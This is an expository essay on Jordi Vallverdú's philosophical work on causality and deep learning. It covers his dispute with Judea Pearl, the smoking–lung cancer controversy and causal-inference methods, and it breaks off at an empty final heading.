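# Jordi Vallverdú's philosophical work on causality for artificial intelligence

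## Vallverdú's writings on causality and the ideas behind them

Jordi Vallverdú Segura is a Catalan philosopher at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB) who writes on science, computing and artificial intelligence. Much of his recent work concerns whether a machine that learns statistical patterns can come to know what causes what. Most current AI uses deep learning, which fits many-layered neural networks to data. These networks learn correlations (statistical associations between quantities), whatever produces them. Vallverdú holds that learned correlations can contain partial causal knowledge. His main opponent, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, holds that a machine cannot get such knowledge from data alone and also needs a model of how the world produces the data. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from Pearl's mathematics of causation.

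According to ICREA's profile, *Jordi Vallverdú Segura*, Vallverdú earned a philosophy degree at the Universitat de Barcelona in 1996 and a doctorate at UAB in 2002, with research on controversies over scientific knowledge. He came to causality from that work. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) also lists a degree in traditional music and many talks on artificial emotions, and he went to Kyoto University on a Japanese fellowship in 2011. He teaches UAB's undergraduate course *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*.

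### From statistics to deep learning

Vallverdú's work on causality starts with *The False Dilemma* (2008), which he first gave as a talk in Oviedo in August 2003. It is about the rivalry between the two main schools of statistics. Frequentists define the probability of an event as how often it occurs over a long run of repetitions. Bayesians define it as a person's degree of belief that the event will occur, given the information that person has. During his doctorate, Vallverdú had noticed that statistics, despite its exactness, did not clearly establish causal relationships in the controversies he was studying, and that the experts did not share a single conception of statistics.

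The paper discusses causality mainly in an opening history. Vallverdú calls it perhaps the main topic in the history of thought and traces it from Greek myth and Aristotle to Bertrand Russell, who in 1913 called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He then remarks that a general theory of causality need not be part of statistical practice, and turns to why working scientists choose one school over the other. He looks at practice partly because nobody can see exactly what happens in a scientist's mind, but anyone can watch what scientists do and infer how they think. He also regards the philosophical debate as still open, whereas scientists have to make decisions all the time.

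Vallverdú lists what he calls the non-epistemic values that influence scientists' choice between Bayesian and traditional statistical methods. They include where a scientist trained, how cheap and easy the software is, the ethics of clinical trials, what journals require and whether the method gets results. For example, statisticians at the Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy moved to Bayesian methods more because the traditional ones often failed on their routine problems than because a philosophical argument had convinced them. For these reasons, Vallverdú thinks the Bayesians were winning. He calls the dilemma in his title false because a real dilemma offers equally undesirable options, whereas scientists had enough reasons to choose.

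Some of his evidence is thin. He reports that a Google search returned 869,000 results for "Bayesian" and 18,300 for "frequentist", but frequentists seldom need the label, since most researchers saw their methods as simply statistics for most of the twentieth century. He also suggests that when a method succeeds in practice, the theory behind it has usually succeeded too. This is hard to reconcile with a remark he quotes, that many who took up Bayesian methods did so without the Bayesian philosophy. Whether a method finds causes is a separate question from whether it is popular, easy to apply and useful, and the distinction matters again for deep learning.

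In the following years he turned to epidemiology, where researchers often cannot experiment on people and must infer causes from statistics. He spoke on causal reasoning in the field at a Helsinki congress in 2015, and in 2016 offered ten tips on the subject to "a Young Epidemiologist". His short book *Bayesians Versus Frequentists* (2016) is about the old dispute between these two schools of statistics. It takes what its publisher calls a naturalistic approach, beginning with the sense of number found in nature and ending with a position that Vallverdú calls "heuristic pragmatism". A heuristic is a fast, fallible rule for reaching a judgement. Schulte (2016), who reviewed the book for the Mathematical Association of America, read it as arguing that Bayesianism is superior.

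Machine learning becomes central in Vallverdú's *Approximate and Situated Causality in Deep Learning* (2020), an article in the journal *Philosophies*. He answers Pearl's criticisms of deep learning and proposes that deep learning yields "approximate" causal knowledge, always from within some community's standards and assumptions. By the time the article appeared, he had money and time for the subject through a €200,000 award from the Catalan research institution ICREA for 2020 to 2024. In *Causality for Artificial Intelligence*, Vallverdú (2024) likens the award to five sabbatical years in a row.

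That book, published by Springer in June 2024, runs to about a hundred pages. Vallverdú presents it as the first volume of a series on the philosophy of AI and wants it to clarify open debates about causality and machine learning, especially counterfactual reasoning. He wrote it mainly for engineers and others working in AI, then for fellow philosophers of computing, and then for anyone curious. According to the publisher's summary, the book examines how living things deal with causal relationships and how machine learning might copy them. On this view, statistics are "only one of the necessary tools" for making machines intelligent, and counterfactual thinking is the other. In the acknowledgements, Vallverdú thanks Pearl for early suggestions, "even with his criticisms against my position". He also thanks Clark Glymour, a philosopher who works on discovering causes from data, and Vladimir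 Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory.

The bookseller Sack lists the book's ten chapters. The first two cover the concept of causality and its place in AI, and the next two cover causal thinking in nonhuman minds and in humans. Chapter five covers the pitfalls and triumphs of causal AI, and chapter six covers generative AI, which took off while Vallverdú was writing. The next three cover counterfactual thinking for machines, algorithmic causality and retrocausality (causes that come after their effects). The closing chapter is titled "My Kingdom for a Causal Algorithm". This account of the book is based on its preface, acknowledgements, chapter titles and publisher's summary. The detailed arguments come from the 2020 article.

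### Pearl's three levels of causal question

Both the article and the book assume a scheme from Pearl (2018), *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. Pearl sorts questions into three levels by the kind of information needed to answer them.

Association is the lowest level. A shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can learn this from its till receipts. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where one observes x.

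The next level up is intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. An example is predicting what would happen to sales if the shop doubled the price. The receipts may include weeks when the price was high, but whatever raised it, perhaps a shortage, may also have changed what customers were willing to pay. Pearl writes the probability of an outcome y under an intervention as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that x is set rather than just observed.

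The top level covers counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened in a given case had something been different. For example, if I took an aspirin and my headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? The notation P(y_x | x′, y′) means the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

The order of the levels matters because someone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is not true. Passive observation, however extensive, cannot in general answer questions about intervention, and no experiment can show what would have happened to a treated person without the treatment. Pearl places deep learning on the bottom level, and Vallverdú disputes this.

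To reach the upper levels one needs assumptions about how the data arise, and a structural causal model is a way of writing them down. It is a set of equations, one per variable, saying how each variable is produced by its causes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From statistical to causal learning*, give the general form:

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

Here PA_i stands for the direct causes ("parents") of X_i, U_i for everything else that affects it, treated as random, and f_i for the rule that turns these into a value. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, and not the reverse. Rain causes mud, so rain appears on the right-hand side of the equation for mud, not the other way around. Drawing an arrow from every cause to its effect gives a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram whose arrows form no loops, so nothing is among its own causes.

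Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into that variable.

### Two models of smoking and cancer

The following example uses invented figures, which do not reflect actual risks, to show what the equations add to the data. It is about smoking because Vallverdú discusses the real controversy, in which the statistician R. A. Fisher attributed the link between smoking and lung cancer to a false correlation.

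In model A, half the population carries a genotype. Carriers smoke with probability 80% and non-carriers with probability 20%. Carriers get cancer with probability 10% and non-carriers with probability 1%, whether or not they smoke. The DAG has one arrow from genotype to smoking and another from genotype to cancer. The genotype is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other.

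Suppose a researcher records only who smokes and who gets cancer. Half the population smokes. Of the smokers, 80% are carriers, so their cancer risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. Of the non-smokers, 20% are carriers, so their risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. Smokers get cancer about three times as often as non-smokers, even though smoking has no effect on cancer risk in this example.

In model B, smoking itself raises the risk of cancer from 2.8% to 8.2%, and the genotype has no effect. Half the population smokes, for unrelated reasons. The DAG has a single arrow, from smoking to cancer.

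Among 10,000 people, both models predict 410 smokers with cancer, 4,590 smokers without, 140 non-smokers with cancer and 4,860 without. A neural network trained on these records would learn to predict a cancer rate of 8.2% for smokers and 2.8% for non-smokers, and it would be right whichever model is true. More records of the same kind would make the two percentages more precise but would not show which model is true.

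If a government then bans smoking, the equation for smoking in model A is replaced with "no one smokes", and genes are left alone. Half the population still carries the genotype, so the risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. Forcing everyone to smoke also gives 5.5%. This calculation differs from the earlier ones only in its weights. Among observed smokers, 80% are carriers, but among people forced to smoke, half are, as in the whole population. In model B, a ban lowers the risk to 2.8%, and compulsory smoking raises it to 8.2%.

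| Quantity | Model A (genotype causes both) | Model B (smoking causes cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk observed among smokers | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Cancer risk observed among non-smokers | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Cancer risk if everyone is made to smoke | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Cancer risk if no one may smoke | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Chance that a smoker with cancer would have escaped it by not smoking | 0% | 66%, on the simplest equations |

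A researcher could tell the models apart by measuring the genotype. In model A, carriers who smoke and carriers who don't would have the same risk. A trial that assigned smoking at random would also distinguish the models, though it would raise ethical problems. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use a similar toy example from genetics, in which two genes correlate equally strongly with a trait. Switching off one gene lowers the trait, but switching off the other has no effect because it only shares a cause with the trait.

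The last row of the table is about whether one person who smoked and has cancer would have avoided it by not smoking. In model A she certainly would not have, since smoking does not appear in the equation for cancer. In model B the answer depends on the equation. In the simplest version, each person has a fixed susceptibility, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. Smokers get cancer if their number is below 0.082, and non-smokers if theirs is below 0.028. Since this smoker has cancer, her number is below 0.082. She would have stayed well without smoking if it is above 0.028, and the chance of that is 0.054 / 0.082, or about 66%.

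But suppose each person has two independently drawn numbers, one determining whether she falls ill if she smokes and the other whether she falls ill if she does not. The risks under intervention are still 8.2% and 2.8%. We can now infer nothing about a smoker's second number from the fact that she fell ill, so the chance that she would have stayed well had she not smoked is 97.2%. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish these two versions of model B, because each person in it would either smoke or not, never both. Pearl makes the same point about drug trials, where nobody can go back to the patients who took the drug and see how they would have done without it.

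## Approximate and situated causality

Vallverdú's 2020 article does not formally define the two ideas in its title, approximate and situated causality. By situated causality he means, roughly, that causal claims depend on the standards, aims and background assumptions of the people who make them. He uses approximate causality for the partial causal knowledge that learned correlations can give. He combines the two ideas when he says that deep learning provides a "situated approximation to reality", which relies on measures of correlation designed by the communities that use it. The following argument is pieced together from the article, which does not set it out in steps.

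### From background assumptions to approximate knowledge

The argument starts from the Duhem–Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. It holds that nobody can test a scientific hypothesis in isolation, because every test also relies on background assumptions. Suppose a researcher expects lung cancer patients to have smoked more than other patients, and the records show no difference. The researcher cannot tell from the failed prediction whether the hypothesis is wrong, the patients misremembered their habits, or the hospital misdiagnosed them.

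Vallverdú adds that ideas of causality have varied with culture and period. On his account, most early Greek philosophers derived everything from a single origin and left no room for chance, while Buddhist, Hindu, Confucian and Taoist thinkers treated causality as something the human mind reconstructs. In the late nineteenth century causality became statistical, and in the twentieth scientists came to accept that one event can have many causes. This history is very compressed, and it shows only that people have thought about causes in different ways, some of which may be better than others.

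Vallverdú then argues that data do not determine their own interpretation. People choose what to measure, which patterns matter and when a result is good enough. He quotes Borges's story of an empire whose mapmakers drew a map as large as the empire itself. Later generations found the map useless. A usable description has to leave things out, and what it can leave out depends on its purpose. Pearl would accept much of this, and the two invented models of smoking and cancer illustrate it.

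Vallverdú concludes from this that causal claims are relative to a community's standards. If nobody has ever had causal knowledge free of assumptions, there is less reason to refuse to call what deep learning finds causal knowledge. He tells readers not to overestimate causality, "because perhaps we have never truly achieved it".

This last step is the weakest, because an approximation has to be close to what it approximates. In the invented model where a genotype causes both smoking and cancer, the correlation between smoking and cancer is far from the true effect of smoking, which is zero. Vallverdú therefore needs a way to tell which correlations approximate causal effects.

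### Connection, weight and length

Vallverdú does say that such a method should specify the "smoothness" between causal relations, which he explains only as the required level of causal connectivity. This seems to mean how tightly a supposed cause must connect to its effect before a community accepts the link. He also wants a way to evaluate the "causal weight and length" of events with several causes. Weight is presumably how much each cause contributes, and length how many links of the chain an explanation must include. He would also consider economy in the number of causes, confidence in the result, the risks of relying on it and its coherence with the rest of science. He offers no scale for any of these criteria and no rule for weighing them against each other.

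John Snow's study of London's 1854 cholera epidemic illustrates the idea. As the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) recounts in *The Environment and Disease*, Snow compared the customers of two water companies and counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses where the water was polluted and 5 where it was free of sewage. He could blame the water about thirty years before Robert Koch isolated the microbe.

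The other case is from South Wales, where about a thousand people worked at a nickel refinery or drew its pension. Sixteen of them died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one expected from national death rates. Men who joined after certain changes at the refinery in 1923 had no excess of the disease. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call the work dangerous.

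In Vallverdú's terms, the causal weight was large in both cases, although the middle of the causal chain was unknown. Such knowledge can fairly be called approximate. But the investigators had more than a correlation, because the changes of 1923 worked much like an intervention, even though nobody had planned them as an experiment.

### Pluralism, relativism and causes in the mind

Situated causality resembles several better-known positions, including causal pluralism, which holds that there is more than one kind of causal relation, or more than one legitimate concept of cause. For example, a cause might be something that produces its effect through a mechanism, or just something that makes a difference to whether the effect occurs. Vallverdú is sympathetic to pluralism and cites a call for it in epidemiology. But a pluralist can think that each kind of causal claim is true or false regardless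 of who makes it, and someone who recognises only one kind of cause can agree that communities set different standards for accepting causal claims.

Vallverdú is not a relativist about truth either, at least not consistently. A relativist would say that "smoking causes cancer" can be true for one community and false for another. Vallverdú calls Fisher's arguments against the link "silly" and says Fisher had no real epistemic reasons for them. That criticism makes sense only if Fisher was mistaken, not just a member of a different community.

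Some writers go further and place causation in the mind. *Applying the Bradford Hill Criteria for Causation to Repetitive Head Impacts*, a medical paper on brain disease, describes causation as "an interpretation, not an entity". Vallverdú attributes a similar view to Eastern philosophers, but he concludes by connecting causality, through data, to the physical mechanisms that generate statistical dependencies. These mechanisms exist outside the mind, but communities differ in how they identify them and when they are satisfied.

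Lange and Kording (2025) take a position related to his in *Causality in the human niche*, but are clearer on this point. They describe causality as "operational, contextual, and subjective" and argue that limited agents do well with good-enough causal models. But they hold that a causal model must distinguish an agent's actions from its observations, which a list of learned correlations does not do. They also state flatly that the association between smoking and lung cancer is causal, and that more data alone could not have settled the matter.

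### Hill and the word "cause"

Vallverdú tests his view on epidemiology and finds that even in this narrow, specialised field the meaning of "cause" is somewhat fuzzy. He quotes Hill, who said in 1965 that he had neither the wish nor the skill to discuss the meaning of causation. Vallverdú writes that such reluctance led epidemiologists to abandon "cause" for other words such as "determinant".

Hill declined to define causation, but he still used the word, including in his lecture's subtitle, "Association or Causation?". He offered nine viewpoints from which to study an association "before we cry causation", including its strength, whether different researchers find it repeatedly, whether the supposed cause comes first and whether a larger dose does more harm. He insisted that none of the nine was indispensable. For preventive medicine, he thought the decisive question was whether changing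 a feature of the environment would change how often the disease occurs, which is a question about intervention, on Pearl's second level. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* interprets his idea of cause as counterfactual. His refusal to define causation is therefore weak evidence that epidemiologists lacked a shared idea of what a cause is.

Vallverdú's other point is that diseases have many causes, which epidemiologists came to call a "web of causation". Hill agreed that several causes are generally more likely than one. He noted that milk can carry scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid, so before anyone knew of bacteria, a doctor who demanded one cause per disease might have wrongly ruled out milk. Having many causes makes it harder to say which one deserves attention, and the answer may well depend on who is asking. A farmer might look at the milk and a bacteriologist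 at the microbe, and both can be right because their claims are about different links in the same causal chain.

### Fisher against Doll and Hill

The main case is the dispute over smoking. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients from twenty London hospitals with 709 patients of the same sex and age who had other diseases. Each group included 649 men, of whom 2 in the cancer group and 27 in the other group had never been smokers. Among the men who smoked, 26% of the cancer patients and 13.5% of the others had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day.

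The study also shows how researchers can test the background assumptions that the Duhem–Quine thesis describes. The interviewers nearly always knew who was supposed to have cancer, and this could have influenced what they wrote down. But 209 of the patients the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. Their recorded smoking habits were like those of other patients without lung cancer, and very different from those of patients who had it. Doll and Hill therefore had good evidence against interviewer bias. Every test relies on assumptions, but researchers can often test those too, so a community has less freedom than Vallverdú's argument suggests.

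Doll and Hill ruled out the possibility that cancer makes people smoke, because the patients had taken up smoking before they had symptoms. They wrote only that they could not envisage a common cause. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing the disease.

In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, Fisher (1957) proposed that a person's genotype might influence both smoking and lung cancer, or that a precancerous condition might lead people to smoke. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) supported the genetic explanation with data on German twins, whose smoking habits differed distinctly in 24% of the identical pairs and 51% of the non-identical pairs.

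According to Vallverdú, Fisher affirmed that a false correlation accounts for the whole link. Fisher was more cautious in his letters. He accepted that the correlation was real but objected to reading it as causal. He claimed only that nobody had yet excluded his alternative explanations, not that he had proved them.

Vallverdú also quotes Fisher as writing that smoking cigarettes had "considerable prophylactic value" against lung cancer. The passage comes from a second letter, of August 1958, not the July letter that Vallverdú cites, and it is about inhaling. In the August letter, *Cancer and Smoking*, Fisher (1958) pointed out that lung cancer patients inhaled less often than other patients, so anyone who inferred causes from correlations would have to conclude that inhaling protects the lungs. He meant this as an absurd consequence of his opponents' reasoning, not as his own belief.

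The anomaly was in Doll and Hill's own figures, where 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the other smokers. Fisher (1959), in *Inhaling*, reworked the counts for men and found about 10% fewer cancers among inhalers than he would expect if inhaling made no difference. But Doll and Hill had also compared the cancer patients with all the other patients they interviewed, allowing for age and sex, and the difference then nearly vanished. Even so, they admitted it was odd that inhaling did no visible harm.

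### Cornfield's inequality

In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, answered Fisher by asking how strong his common cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer and a genotype explains the whole association. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the genotype and p₀ the share of non-smokers. Carriers get cancer with probability r₁ and everyone else with the lower probability r₀. Then

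risk among smokers / risk among non-smokers = [r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)] / [r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀)]

If only carriers got cancer, r₀ would be zero and the ratio would equal p₁/p₀. Any cancer among non-carriers adds the same amount, r₀, to the top and the bottom, which pulls the ratio towards 1. So the ratio of risks cannot exceed p₁/p₀.

Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, so to explain the difference, the genotype would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 5% of non-smokers carried it, at least 45% of smokers would have to. If more than a ninth of non-smokers carried it, the genotype could not explain the difference. In the invented model, carriers were four times as common among smokers, so the genotype could not have produced more than a fourfold difference in risk, whatever cancer rates were chosen.

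The genotype would also have to multiply a person's cancer risk at least ninefold, as Leppälä (2023) explains in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*. Later statisticians tightened these conditions. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014) applies them to a genotype with three variants and an observed risk ratio of 10.7. By its measures, the genotype's links to smoking and to cancer must both be at least 10.7, and the stronger must be at least 40.77.

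Statisticians now call this kind of calculation a sensitivity analysis, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes Cornfield's as the first and arguably the most successful. Geneticists later found variants on chromosome 15 that affect smoking. According to *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026), they also affect lung cancer directly, as Fisher had supposed. But two copies of the variant multiply the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7 at a given level of smoking, which is far too little to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. The title of another study, *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk*, suggests that the effect is indirect. If the variants raise the risk only by making people smoke more, they are not a confounder, because the added risk comes from smoking itself.

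### Situated causality or bad judgement?

Much of the dispute looks like bad judgement on Fisher's part. His twin data addressed only whether genes influence smoking, which is half of his hypothesis, and he did not estimate how strongly the same genes would have to influence lung cancer. He also argued that smoking could not explain the rise in lung cancer, because smoking had increased mostly among women while the disease had increased faster among men. Seven years earlier, Doll and Hill had offered a likely explanation, that lung cancer appears decades after people start smoking and most women old enough to get it had never smoked or had only recently begun. According to *Causation, mediation and explanation*, the rapid rise in lung cancer effectively refuted the genetic hypothesis. However, Fisher had already said that he never meant genes to explain the rise.

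Fisher and Hill also applied different standards of proof. Fisher held that only a definite experiment could rule out a common cause or reverse causation as the explanation for a statistical association. Hill asked whether any other explanation was at least as likely. But they seem to have meant much the same thing by "cause". Fisher worried that blaming cigarettes would keep people from recognising and preventing "other and more genuine causes", so he too took a cause to be something one could act on to prevent disease. The dispute therefore shows that standards of proof vary, but Vallverdú needs more than that to show that causality itself is situated. He himself concludes that Fisher had strong causal evidence and did not want to accept it, which amounts to accusing Fisher of bad judgement.

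Vallverdú would do better to rest his case on Cornfield. The inequality is mathematical and holds in every community, but to conclude from it that smoking causes cancer, one must also judge that no genotype is nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Scientists in 1959 could not make that judgement from records of smoking and cancer, so they relied on what they knew and found plausible. This is close to what Vallverdú means by "situated". It also gives "approximate" a clearer meaning, since a correlation comes close to a causal effect to the extent that people can put a limit on how strong the confounding might be. By this test, the correlation between smoking and coronary thrombosis is a much poorer approximation than the one between smoking and cancer. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers, and Hill remarked that it was much easier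 there to think of some other feature of smokers' lives that might be responsible.

The aim also affects how much evidence is enough. Hill would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that epidemiologists cite his nine viewpoints but overlook this lesson about weighing harms and benefits. Hill thought, though, that scientists should first judge the evidence without regard to the consequences, and only then decide whether it is strong enough to act on.

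This reply makes a good case that the standards for accepting and acting on causal claims are situated, but a weaker case for deep learning. Vallverdú expects neural networks to help epidemiologists by, for example, estimating people's exposure to environmental hazards from images, phone movements and social media. Better exposure measurements would make correlations more accurate, but someone would still have to work out how strong a confounder could be.

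## The dispute with Judea Pearl over deep learning and counterfactuals

Vallverdú's 2020 article defends deep learning against the charge that it finds nothing but correlations. The charge is Pearl's, and his 2018 paper makes it in roughly three steps:

1. Machine learning, as people practise it, adjusts a system's parameters to fit observed data, so the system learns associations.
2. Associations do not settle what an intervention would do, and the results of interventions do not settle counterfactuals.
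3. Science and human-level intelligence need answers to questions of both kinds.

It follows that no machine can reach human-level intelligence by learning from data alone. Pearl thinks reaching it would take "the symbiotic collaboration of data and models".

The second step is mathematical. The two invented models of smoking and cancer are an example, since they predict the same records but different results of a ban. A possible objection to the first step is that deep learning is more than curve fitting, because engineers work hard to stop networks from fitting accidents of their training data. Pearl replies that the goal makes no difference, because a system stays at the level of association as long as it optimises some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside them.

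The third step is closer to a conjecture. Pearl supports it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Babylonian astronomers predicted events in the sky better than their Greek rivals, but the Greeks, with their wild models of fire-filled tubes and holes, went on to measure the Earth. The example shows that models can be fruitful, but it doesn't show that intelligence is impossible without them.

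Pearl does have a job for deep learning. In his scheme, a researcher gives a program some causal assumptions, drawn as a graph, along with a question and some data. The program works out whether the assumptions and data can answer the question, and reports failure if they can't. If Z is the only common cause of X and Y, the answer is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

In the invented genotype model, this calculation gave a cancer risk of 5.5% whether people were made to smoke or prevented from smoking. Neural networks are good at estimating quantities like P(y | x, z) from large, messy datasets. But the data can't supply or refute the graph in this example, because an arrow connects every pair of variables. Pearl accepts that a search program can sometimes narrow down the possible graphs, given mild assumptions. So he objects to learning without causal assumptions, not to neural networks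 as such.

### Vallverdú's replies

Vallverdú begins by likening Pearl's complaint to three familiar ones: that deep learning is a black box, that it produces bad output from bad data, and that it resembles John Searle's Chinese room, where a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. None of these is quite Pearl's point. A fully transparent system trained on perfect records still could not tell the two smoking models apart, and Pearl believes that computers can reason about causes if they have a causal model.

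The more important reply is that deep learning depends on context as well as data. People select the data, set the goals, choose the measures of success and decide what to do with the results, so the whole process is never blind. This is a fair description of how scientists use neural networks, but accepting it means accepting most of what Pearl asked for. An epidemiologist who records genotypes because they might influence both smoking and cancer has made a causal assumption, and so has joined data to a model. Other human choices, such as telling a network to minimise its prediction errors, leave the two smoking models as hard to distinguish as before.

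Pearl and Vallverdú are also answering different questions, so one can accept both of their positions. Pearl argues that a machine could not reach human-level intelligence from data alone. Vallverdú argues that deep learning is a reliable tool for people seeking knowledge, which he says "is not an automated process".

Vallverdú replies that counterfactuals guarantee nothing. Several incompatible accounts can fit the same facts, so a counterfactual can be completely wrong. He adds that counterfactuals tied to an established body of rules can block new thinking, and that without such rules they are "just fiction or an empty mental experiment". He is right that a counterfactual is only as good as the model behind it, as the rival answers of 66% and 97.2% in the smoking example showed. But that is a reason to state one's model openly and to say when a question has no answer, as Pearl's program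 is meant to do, rather than to abandon counterfactuals. Vallverdú himself calls building them into algorithms a good idea.

He also makes the broad claim that deep learning is already using counterfactuals, but gives little support for it. The section with that title names no network that uses them. Elsewhere in the article he cites one method that ranks the parts of an image-recognition network by their "counterfactual importance", and another that learns a causal graph from data recorded over time. The first concerns what the network would have done without one of its parts, which is a counterfactual about the network rather than the world. The second comes closer, but answering counterfactual questions also requires the equations that relate the variables in the graph.

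### Invariance across environments

Vallverdú is more persuasive when he discusses methods that look for something other than a correlation in a single dataset. One comes from Léon Bottou, a researcher at Facebook's AI laboratory, who connects causation with invariance across environments. A causal relationship should hold in many settings, while a correlation due to a confounder may change between them.

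The invented smoking models show how this can work. In the original population, 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke. Suppose half the people in a second city are also carriers, but the smoking rates are 60% and 40%, perhaps because cigarettes are cheaper there. If the genotype causes both smoking and cancer, the cancer rate falls from 8.2% to 6.4% among smokers and rises from 2.8% to 4.6% among non-smokers. If smoking itself causes cancer, the rates are 8.2% and 2.8% in both cities. A researcher could therefore tell the models apart by comparing the cities, without genetic data.

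Drawing on the Duhem–Quine thesis, Vallverdú cautions that invariance could itself result from a completely mistaken research setup. If the genotype influenced smoking equally in every city studied, the misleading correlation would be stable. And if the second city also had worse air, a real effect of smoking might look unstable. The method therefore needs assumptions about how the environments differ, as well as records labelled by city rather than simply pooled. Because the difference between the cities works like an unplanned intervention, the method is less of a counterexample to Pearl than it seems.

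### Causal deconvolution

Vallverdú calls a method that looks for the programs behind the data "the most promising current approach". *Algorithmic Causal Deconvolution of Intertwined Data and Networks by Generating Mechanism* (Zenil, Kiani and colleagues, 2018) describes how to separate data that several mechanisms have produced together.

The method relies on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A string that repeats "01" a thousand times has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while the results of a thousand coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. No program can compute this length in general, so Zenil and colleagues estimate it by running a huge number of small programs and recording how often each small pattern comes out. If m is the probability that a random program produces a pattern,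 the pattern's complexity is about −log₂ m, so common outputs count as simple. For larger data, they cut the data into blocks and sum the complexities of the distinct blocks, adding log₂ n for a block that occurs n times. A block with a complexity of 10 bits that occurs 8 times adds 13 bits to the total, not 80. They then look for regions that programs of similar length can generate, and treat these as coming from the same source.

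Zenil and colleagues tested their method on networks and on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. These tests are convenient because the researchers know the rules that generated the data. They call the work mostly conceptual. They also build on Pearl's ideas about counterfactuals and interventions, and offer the method as an alternative to statistical techniques, which they say include deep neural networks. This makes the work odd evidence for a defence of deep learning against Pearl.

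Vallverdú worries instead that real causes behave differently under different local conditions. For example, a gene may be active in one environment but not another. Someone has to decide where the system under study begins and ends, and he wants people to supervise these decisions. A more basic difficulty is that both smoking models generate the same table of smokers and cancers, so a program that reproduces the table may not work the way the world does. Preferring the shorter program is also an assumption, though often a sensible one.

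### Closer to Pearl by 2024

In 2020, Vallverdú wrote that counterfactuals "just add some value (or not)". Four years later, the summary of his book presented counterfactual thinking as necessary, alongside statistics, for making machines intelligent. It also described combining statistics with reasoning on DAGs, the diagrams that Pearl did much to develop, as one of his most promising advances.

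This shifts Vallverdú's emphasis towards Pearl's position without fully conceding to it. The 2020 article already included some praise for counterfactuals and for combining neural networks with symbolic programs, though the book's summary is hard to reconcile with the part of the article that played counterfactuals down. Pearl did not come round to Vallverdú's view either, since Vallverdú thanks him for suggestions in the acknowledgements but also records his criticisms.

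### What an adaptable agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind proved a theorem that bears directly on the dispute. They asked whether an agent must have learned a causal model to cope well with changes in its environment.

Suppose a doctor should scan a patient's lungs only if the risk of cancer is above 4%. If the government bans smoking, the risk is 5.5% in the genotype model, so she should scan, but 2.8% in the model where smoking causes cancer, so she should not. If the government instead makes a randomly chosen group smoke and stops everyone else from smoking, the genotype model implies that she should scan however many people smoke. In the other model, she should stop scanning once fewer than about 22% of people smoke, because the average risk is then below 4%. Someone who saw only her decisions could tell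 which model she was using, and could learn something about the size of the effect from the share of smokers at which she stopped scanning.

The proof uses the same method on a larger scale. For almost all decision problems of this type, the best decisions under every such change determine the whole causal graph, and its probabilities, for everything that influences the outcome the agent cares about. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, an approximate model can still be recovered from them. This model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall when the shortfall is small. Richens and Everitt thus define approximate causal knowledge much more exactly than Vallverdú did. On their account, the quality of a system's causal knowledge depends on how well the system performs when things change, regardless of how strong the correlations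 in its data are.

The theorem applies only if the agent can handle changes to every relevant variable and its decision does not affect the environment. The second condition excludes most games and robotics, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. Agents with narrower abilities may need to learn much less. For example, *General agents contain world models (2025)* shows that an agent that optimizes only its next step need not learn where its actions lead.

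Pearl was right, then, that a sufficiently adaptable machine needs a causal model, but nobody has to write the model in by hand. Richens and Everitt mention a neural network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match. However, training doesn't always produce a causal model, and it cannot do so if the data fail to determine the causal structure. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network trained only on the smoking records could learn one.

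### Causes in the training text

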